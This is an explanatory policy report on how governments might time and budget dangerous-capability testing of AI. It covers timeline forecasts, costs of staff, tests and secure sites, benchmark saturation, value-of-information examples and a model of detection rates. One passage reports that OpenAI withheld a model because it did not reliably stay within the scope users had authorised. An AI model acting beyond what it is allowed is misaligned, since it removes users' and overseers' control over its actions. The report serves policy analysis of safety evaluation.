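# When governments should invest in testing AI for dangerous capabilities, given uncertain timelines

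## What decision do governments face, and why can forecasts not settle it?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to run such tests, including the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. These institutes need specialist staff, suites of tests, computing power, secure buildings, access to the models and some legal powers, which together make up a country's testing capacity. Building that capacity can take well over a year, and nobody knows when the systems that would justify the expense will arrive, but governments still have to decide how much to spend and how soon.

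### What the tests are and who runs them

A common way to test whether an AI model can carry out cyber attacks is the capture-the-flag exercise, adapted from competitions for human hackers. The tester hides a short string of text in a computer system with deliberate security flaws, gives the model an attacker's ordinary tools, and records whether it retrieves the text. Harder versions use a simulated company network that the model must cross in many steps.

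The Virology Capabilities Test, a well-known example from biology, poses the kind of problem a virologist meets when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, used it to compare AI models with teams of human virologists. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top performers, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The test measures know-how through written answers, so a high score does not prove that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

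Automated AI research is a less obvious danger. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a company could move from one generation to the next faster than outsiders could check the results. METR, an independent evaluator, looked for signs of this inside Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR staff also test publicly available models for research ability, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as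 they grow.

Developers run tests as well. After testing its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic could not rule out that the model might advise novices on producing bioweapons, and it added safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists cites this case in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which argues for a much larger CAISI. One of its reasons is that some tests are hard to leave to private bodies. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon involves secret data, and some evaluations require the model's full internal parameters, which a hostile state would like to steal.

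### Build, begin or wait

A government can build its full testing capacity at once, build a first stage and expand it later, or wait and rely on developers and independent evaluators in the meantime. The first stage would be a small working team plus whatever takes longest to procure.

The Federation of American Scientists favours a staged approach, which it says would hold up under a range of possible timelines. In the first six months, CAISI would borrow classified computing facilities from the Department of Energy's laboratories and start procuring a high-security facility of its own. Construction would begin after a year, and full capacity would follow after 18 months or more. Setup would cost $155 million to $275 million. Procurement starts early because secure computing takes a long time to acquire, even though the government may not need all of it immediately.

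The first of two possible mistakes is to pay for testing capacity that the government never needs, or that is obsolete by the time it does. Tests can become obsolete quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A test can no longer distinguish between models once every new one scores near the top, so an institute that had bought a test suite of similar difficulty would have had to replace it within a year.

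The other error is to be unready when a capability arrives. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that standards and evaluation protocols "cannot be spun up at the eleventh hour." They argue that officials without their own means of assessment end up either clamping down on a model or tolerating it, on thin evidence in both cases. Some of these decisions cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, users can remove its safeguards and no government can recall it.

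Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, acting early may entrench weak or badly aimed measures, while waiting for fuller evidence may leave society exposed. Governments will probably have reason to use test results soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030.

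### The forecasts of 2026

Whether governments should build testing capacity now or wait depends partly on when dangerous AI systems will arrive. Forecasters who publish AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach given levels of ability, disagree by more than twenty years.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The standing panel of experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the late end.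 The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, falls between them. The table also gives two estimates from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

| Forecaster | When in 2026 | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
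| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus community | Undated reading | First general AI system | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 2047 |
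| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April to May | The same | 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) |

The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The expert panel's milestone requires an AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The panel's dates also assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

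But people also disagree when asked the same narrow question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The forecast dates have also moved a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all pushed their estimates later over 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident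 in them. METR then assessed Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up from METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. If full testing capacity takes 18 months to build, a government that followed these forecasts would have changed its mind several times before the capacity was ready.

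Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

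Assuming earlier dates than the experts gave would have helped governments over the past 18 months, which is a fair reason to distrust the latest dates in the table. But this doesn't tell governments how much earlier the dates should be, and the forecasters who pushed their dates back during 2025 were also correcting what they thought was a recent mistake. Better forecasters may not solve this problem soon either. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that how far this success carries over to other kinds of question is still unknown.

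### One date does not fit every capability

The forecasts in the table are for general milestones, but a testing institute has to deal with particular capabilities, which can arrive earlier. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find serious security flaws in software. In the same weeks, the expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, so a government that had timed its cyber tests by that date would have been 24 years late.

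Governments therefore have to decide when to invest in testing separately for each capability. For cyber attack, that decision is largely settled, because AI already has the capability and governments can no longer wait for it to arrive. They still have to decide how fast to catch up and how to keep the tests current.

The evidence on biology is less settled. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so within months of the survey. How much this adds to the danger of a real attack remains uncertain, for the reason given above about written tests and laboratory work. It is clearer that a late warning would do more harm here than in cyber security. Companies with early access to Mythos could patch their software within weeks, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, whereas vaccines, stockpiles of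 protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens take far longer. The tests would therefore have to be in place long before the capability fully arrives.

The dispute over automated AI research is partly about how much of it has already happened. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not have been surprised if the true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. AI is a useful tool at the low end of that range, but at the high end there may be almost no warning time left. For this capability, governments may most urgently need access to what developers know, because Anthropic redacted the very evidence that would help an outsider judge which end is closer to the truth.

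### Why a best guess is a fragile basis for a plan

Even for a single capability, it is risky to pick the most likely date and run an ordinary cost-benefit analysis on it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a test centre takes two years to build. Each year it stands ready before the capability arrives costs 10 units, and each year the capability exists and the government cannot test for it costs 100. If the capability will arrive in exactly six years, the best plan is to start building in year four, because the centre then opens just as the capability arrives and neither cost arises. Starting today would waste 40 units, because the centre would be ready four years early.

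If the capability is instead equally likely to arrive in two, six or ten years, the average is still six years, but the better plan changes from starting in year four to starting today. Starting in year four costs 400 units if the capability arrives in two years, nothing if it arrives in six and 40 if it arrives in ten, or about 147 on average. Starting today costs nothing, 40 and 80 units in the same three cases, or 40 on average.

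A defender of cost-benefit analysis will reply that the method was never meant to run on one date, and that it copes perfectly well with a set of odds. This is right as long as somebody can supply the odds. In the example the choice comes down to a single number: if the chance of arrival in year two is above one in eleven, the government should start today, and if it is below, it should start in year four. Small probabilities of early arrival are where forecasters part company. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and the author of Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. (The example is also unfair to waiting in one respect, since it does not let the government learn anything in the first four years and start sooner.)

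A single date also obscures the link between the speed of AI progress and the risk of harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that one reason for the difference is that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Governments are therefore most likely to be unprepared in the futures where being unprepared would do the most harm, and a calculation based on the middle case leaves those futures out.

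Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the odds or on the model for calculating them. A dike engineer with two centuries of river records faces ordinary risk, but predicting sea level in 2150 is closer to deep uncertainty, and so is predicting AI timelines. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to acceleration. It assigns them no probabilities and holds that current evidence cannot rule any of them out, as Xavier reports. METR's finding makes the plateau look less likely than it did, but it does not give the remaining scenarios agreed probabilities. Averaging the forecasts does not help much either, because the midpoint between 2027 and 2050 is a date that neither group proposed, and it would shift depending on which forecasters were included.

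Infrastructure and climate planners have developed methods for making decisions when people don't agree on the probabilities, or when better estimates will come later. No published study appears to have fully applied any of these methods to AI testing, but three seem suited to it.

Real options analysis, which economists adapted from the pricing of financial options, values the right to delay, enlarge or abandon a project. Flood engineers use it to decide whether to raise a dike to its full height now or to lay a wider base, at some extra cost, so that later engineers can raise the dike if water levels rise.

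Robust decision making is a method from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Analysts simulate how each candidate plan would perform in many possible futures and identify the conditions under which it fails. Water agencies in the American West have used it to choose among reservoirs, recycling and conservation when they could not predict how much climate change would reduce their supply.

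Adaptive pathways planning, which Dutch water researchers developed for river deltas, sets out a sequence of measures and the observed conditions that should prompt a switch from one to the next. A delta authority might strengthen its dikes, reserve land for a storm barrier, and build the barrier only once sea level passes a threshold the authority set in advance.

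## What does testing capacity consist of, and how much of its cost is lost if it is never needed?

The parts of testing capacity differ widely in price, build time and how useful they would remain if dangerous AI systems never arrived. Whether a government can start small, wait or change its mind cheaply therefore depends on which parts it buys. Staff account for most of a testing institute's running costs, and answering some questions also requires laboratory trials with human volunteers.

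### A budget made mostly of salaries

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated CAISI's costs by listing the tasks the Trump administration had given the centre and working out how many people each would need. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for the main risks, but would leave many secondary duties undone. An equipped centre that could do everything on the list would cost $84 million.

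| Part of the equipped centre | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million (the remainder) |

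IFP multiplies a senior federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, which gives about $350,000 per technical employee. It assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones and adds 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% to that base for outside contracts and 8% for computing.

For a total of $84 million, these percentages imply about $65 million a year for staff (enough for roughly 185 people), $7 million for contracts and $5.7 million for computing. The stated ratios alone would give a total of only $74 million to $79 million, so IFP probably allowed for more managers and support staff than the ratios imply. Everything else is a percentage of the staff bill, so the total rises in proportion to pay. If the centre had to offer $500,000 per person all-in to compete with AI companies, the same workforce would bring the budget to $120 million.

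Much of this money would pay for things other than dangerous-capability tests. Developing and running tests accounts for $38.3 million of the cost of the four workstreams, and part of that would go to standards. The published breakdown has no line for building a secure site. IFP expects the centre to develop its nuclear, chemical and biological tests with departments that already have the expertise, so the $84 million would pay for a centre that uses other departments' facilities for its most sensitive work.

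### How long a test lasts

IFP argues that once the centre has built its tests, they "can run for many years before needing major updates". The centre could therefore hire many engineers at the start and move them to other work later. If this is right, much of the $24.6 million for tests and standards is a one-off expense. Otherwise the centre will have to keep paying it.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that 29 of 60 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) had saturated, meaning that they no longer clearly separated the top five models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, R. They counted the benchmark as saturated if exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top five models become impossible to tell apart, was at least 0.7. Of the benchmarks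 less than two years old, 43% had saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

Some tests last for years, but a government cannot count on it. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts lasted longer. Keeping the questions secret, which governments are good at, made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence on secrecy is weak.

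Tests closer to a government's needs have become outdated quickly. In February 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still working out how to build its simulated computer networks, or cyber ranges (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). By May 2026 a version of Mythos had completed both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI now caps the amount of text a model may process on its shorter cyber tasks, because without the cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a meaningful result.

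METR has had similar trouble. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, it described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

By a rough calculation, a test suite that stays ahead of the models for many years would need very long tasks. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, a suite would need tasks about 34 times as long as those models can do today to stay ahead for two years, and about 7,000 times as long for five. Starting from one-hour tasks, the five-year suite would need tasks that take an expert three and a half years of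 full-time work. Testers usually pay people to attempt the tasks to measure how long they take. The Decoder reports that METR has assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled research work. At that rate, a single attempt at one of these tasks would cost about $1 million. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, so the tasks may need to be even longer.

IFP's claim is more plausible for the equipment used to run the tests than for the questions themselves. AISI runs its ranges on servers that can imitate almost any office network, and it is now adding new ranges and active defences instead of starting again. An old test still has some use after the best models pass it, because capabilities soon get cheaper and the test can show when a small or freely downloadable model has caught up. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that tests typically last a few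 generations of models, and that testers can keep an unbroken record if each new test overlaps with the one it replaces. But someone has to write the new tests, so a government would be wise to budget for replacing the hardest ones every year or two.

New tests can also arrive late. In October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale AI and CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI) had announced 20 months earlier. The best models already scored about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

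### What a single evaluation costs

IFP's assumption that computing costs 8% of the base is also questionable, because computing costs depend more on the models and tests than on the number of employees. Costs per evaluation vary widely. The figures below come from AISI, Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026), Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) and the organisers of a laboratory trial. A token is a word fragment that a model reads or writes.

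| Evaluation | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber task | One attempt, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
| AISI simulated company network | One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens, about 10 hours | About $80 |
| MLE-Bench | One AI agent entering 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One AI agent trying to reproduce 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
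| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks, once each | About $40,000 |
| Laboratory trial in biology | 153 novices over eight weeks | $1.9 million |

Testers usually need to run a test more than once because an attacker can keep trying, so even one success in ten attempts matters. Hugging Face calculates that running the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Newer models can also cost more to run. Bowley notes that Mythos costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a network attack using the same number of tokens would cost about $400, and ten attempts would cost $4,000.

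AISI also found that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same amount. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no plateau in performance on the simulated networks. A failure on an $80 budget therefore doesn't rule out success on an $800 one, so AISI has to decide how much an attacker would plausibly spend.

Hugging Face argues that AI safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. This is more plausible for a university group than for a well-funded national institute. The $5.7 million implied by IFP's model would pay for about 17 of those $320,000 exercises a year. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a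 year, which would fit within the same budget. Long tasks could make that budget inadequate. For example, METR recently gave AI models up to $10,000 to spend on one research problem.

### Trials with people

An organisation called Active Site tested whether beginners could do laboratory work with an AI's help by randomly assigning 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. An ethics board had to approve the plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

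AI seemed to help with individual steps, but it made no significant difference to how many people completed all three core tasks. This surprised most of the experts who had made predictions. A cheaper trial on computers had a much more worrying result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two trials used different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a government that paid only for the cheaper trial could have badly overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory.

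The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Time was a bigger problem than money. According to METR (2026), four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running, so its findings about AI aged within months. The results for people without AI should last longer, since later trials can use them as a baseline. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Running a trial every six months, as METR proposes, would cost about $3.8 million a year at the same price, or less than 5% of IFP's equipped budget.

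### Secure sites and borrowed ones

Most tests can run over a connection to the developer's own servers. A few require the government to hold a copy of the model, which makes the building expensive. The Federation of American Scientists wants a site that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by a hostile state. It cites researchers who believe that no existing data centre or AI company meets that standard, so some of the security methods would need research, which adds to the build time.

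Computers account for a modest share of the cost of testing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its models in 2024. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the rate Hugging Face uses in its calculations, renting 128 to 512 chips for a year would cost about $3 million to $11 million. The federation's set-up estimate of $155 million to $275 million must therefore be mostly for other things, presumably security and construction.

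Governments can avoid some of this by renting what they need or by borrowing it, as the federation proposes for CAISI's first months. For cyber tests, SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made simulated networks that the company will host and maintain. SpecterOps is selling a service, so its claims need checking, but it helped build AISI's ranges. Renting costs more per use, but a government can stop whenever it wants.

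### Why people and access may set the pace

The METR article on the laboratory trial says the main barrier to more trials is a lack of talent, especially people who are good at running operations, and that cost matters less. (The article is also a recruitment appeal for Active Site, which may bias its argument.) Similarly, Ghanem says realistic cyber ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. A larger budget attracts such people only if the institute can pay them enough, and US government pay scales limit what it can offer. IFP says senior researchers would need salaries above the normal federal ceiling, which requires special hiring powers.

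Access to the models is harder to buy. Developers often allow only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, so an institute that begins negotiating when the model is ready will probably be too late to test it before release. A developer also has to trust the institute to protect an unreleased product. The Federation of American Scientists says CAISI's earlier evaluations earned it that kind of credibility in the industry. A new institute would have to build it through its own work.

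Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US centre in 2023, thinks its evaluation teams should have worked inside the AI companies. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) writes that the small team had "neither the funding nor the access" to do so. His account suggests that funding mattered, but that funding alone would not have given the team access to the companies.

Governments could use legal powers to compel access, though this takes political effort and time. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the White House first check whether existing emergency and defence laws allow it to demand access, and ask Congress for new powers only where those laws fall short.

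Even with a law in place, governments can take a long time to obtain expertise. The European Union had already passed its AI Act when it opened a €9 million tender for technical help in May 2025 (MLex, *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*, 2025). Choosing a contractor for the part covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats took about nine months, until SecureBio (2026) announced in February 2026 that its consortium had won. The contract covers threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

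### What a government could recover

A sunk cost is spending that a government cannot recover. The table below draws on evidence for price and build time. Its entries on ageing and cost recovery are judgements, as there seem to be no published figures for either.

| Part | Cost | Build time | How fast it loses value | If the need never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | About $350,000 per person a year | Up to 18 months for a full team | Slowly, if they keep working with new models | Past pay is sunk; the people can move to other public work |
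| Test suites | Tens of thousands of dollars to $2.9 million each | Months to well over a year | Often within two years for the hardest tests | Mostly sunk; grading software and simulated networks are reusable |
| Computing power | About $6 million a year in IFP's equipped centre | Short if rented | Over a few years for purchased chips | Mostly recoverable: end the rental or pass on the chips |
| Secure site | Probably most of a $155–275 million set-up | 18 months or more | Slowly | Partly recoverable, if another agency needs classified computing |
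| Laboratory trials | About $1.9 million each | More than a year for the first | Within months for the AI results | Sunk, apart from the trained team and the baseline |
| Access agreements | Little money, much staff time | Depends on the developers | Quickly if relations lapse | Nothing to resell |
| Legal powers | Little money, much political effort | Depends on the legislature | Slowly | Little money lost |

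Staff with these skills would probably not be idle for long. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (October 2026) announced £100 million of public money for a British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines. The laboratory will need people who understand both AI and biology, as a testing institute does. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised it up to £200 million, mostly in free use of their models. A testing institute would have to be more careful about accepting such help, because it would then depend on the companies whose products it was judging.

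A government deciding whether to build testing capacity should consider how much of the cost it could not recover. Suppose a secure site costs $200 million and another agency would later pay $60 million for it. Before construction starts, the government should count the $140 million it would lose if the need never came, and ask whether a borrowed site would do for now. Once the site is open, that $140 million is gone, so the government should keep the site only if future tests are worth more than the running costs plus the $60 million it could get by selling. Keeping the site open because it cost $200 million would be the sunk-cost fallacy. An institute makes the same mistake if it keeps using an outdated test because the test was expensive.

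Closing an institute can be irreversible too. If its team disperses, a government that changes its mind has to recruit again and win back developers' trust, which could take more than a year. That is a future cost, so officials can properly count it when deciding whether to close.

A government that ran IFP's equipped centre for two years and then shut it would have spent about $168 million and could recover very little of it. But it would have paid most of that sum month by month and could have stopped at many points. A purpose-built secure site requires much of the money before the first test there can begin, so a mistaken early decision to build one would be the hardest to undo.

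## What does a government gain by having tests ready in time?

A government gains from a test only if the result can change what somebody does. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with the result than without it. If officials would let a company release its model whatever the test found, or would stop the release whatever it found, the result has no value for that decision, however accurate the test is.

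### What one result is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Delaying its release until the safeguards are stronger would lose 20 units of benefit. Releasing a dangerous model without those safeguards would cause 300 units of harm.

Without a test, the government should allow the release, because the expected harm is 15 units (5% of 300), less than the 20 units lost by a delay. With a perfect test, it would delay only a dangerous model, and the expected loss would fall to 1 unit (5% of 20). The test is therefore worth 14 units. If the test catches only some dangerous models, its value falls in proportion, so a test with a 60% chance of catching one is worth 8.4 units.

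Now suppose the result arrives after the release, when officials can only warn the people who defend computer networks. If the warning costs 5 units and prevents 100 of the 300 units of harm, even a perfect test is worth only 4.75 units, less than a mediocre test before release.

### How late each action can start

| Action | Latest start that still helps |
|---|---|
| Tightening security around a model inside the company | Before staff use it widely |
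| Delaying or limiting a release | Before release, with no second chance if anyone can download the model |
| Starting a formal government review | Early enough to finish before the planned release |
| Patching software and warning defenders | Soon after release, before freely downloadable models catch up |
| Preparing vaccines, protective equipment and pathogen detection | Well before the capability arrives |

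A company can act on a test result almost immediately. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests on Astra, then an unreleased model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. The next day, OpenAI announced stricter controls and said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them.

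In September OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A government that tested only for dangerous capabilities would probably have missed this problem, because it concerns how the model behaves.

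Governments have influenced releases too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". This shows that officials will intervene before a release, but not that a test result prompted them to.

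An executive order from the same month gives test results a formal role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the order, security agencies must develop a classified test of cyber capability. If a model meets the test's threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to trusted partners. Developers take part voluntarily. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, which usually take METR one to two weeks, but not to write and check new ones.

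Network defenders have more time because the strongest models have so far been closed, meaning users can reach them only through servers the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse and cut off the users responsible. That protection disappears once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, becomes equally capable.

In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this delay at 4 to 7 months. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the delay may not be shrinking steadily.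 AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps made by Mythos and GPT-5.5.

Half a year may not be enough to patch everything. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of critical software flaws in October 2026 and cites a report that emergency cyber teams were under strain. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, but teams already at capacity will need more notice to deal with the next wave.

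### A model of how tests detect danger

How much notice a government gets from a set of tests depends on which levels of danger the tests cover and how good they are. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this relationship mathematically.

The analysis puts all dangers on a single scale, with y denoting the level. The true level of the most capable AI system rises as AI improves, but nobody observes it directly. Each test checks for danger at a particular level.

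Test sensitivity, r(y), measures the quality of the tests at each level. It is a rate per unit of the scale, so it can be greater than 1. It is high where evaluators have several good tests and close to zero where they have almost none. Tests for dangers above the system's true level always come back negative, so the model has no false alarms.

The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger. It can fall below the true level but cannot exceed it.

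For the estimate to be no higher than some level x, every test between x and the true level must miss. One can work out the chance of this by cutting that part of the scale into very thin slices. A slice of width d misses with probability 1 − r·d, and multiplying the probabilities for all the slices gives

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du),

where the integral runs from x to the true level. If the sensitivity is constant at k, the chance that tests covering L levels all miss is simply exp(−kL).

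This formula gives three measures of performance. Bias is how far the estimate falls short of the true level on average. Detection lag is the time between AI crossing a chosen danger threshold and the tests revealing it. The chance of missing the threshold is the probability that the tests never reveal the crossing, even when AI reaches the top of the scale.

In their main example, Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and the maximum at 10, and danger rises by one level per period. They compare a strong and a weak suite of tests. Judging by the graphs and results, the strong suite has a sensitivity of 2 and the weak suite has a sensitivity of 0.5. They then suppose that evaluators have few tests for the worst dangers, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6.

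| Sensitivity of the tests | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | Below 0.01% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 periods |

The 8% is exp(−2.5), because the weak suite has a sensitivity of 0.5 at each of the five levels above the threshold. If its sensitivity drops to 0.1 after the first level, the result is exp(−0.9), or 41%. The strong suite has a sensitivity of 2 at the first level and 0.1 at the other four, which gives exp(−2.4), or 9%. The strong suite does much better because it has a good chance of detecting the crossing before AI moves beyond the well-tested range.

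The weak suite's average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods when its tests get worse, because the average includes only the crossings that the tests detect. The worse tests miss many crossings that the original tests detected late. An institute that judged itself only by its average lag could therefore think it was improving while it missed more crossings.

The bias settles at about 1/k when sensitivity is constant, so the strong suite underestimates danger by about half a level and the weak suite by about two levels. If the threshold lies above the point where tests become sparse, each suite has a more than 80% chance of missing the crossing.

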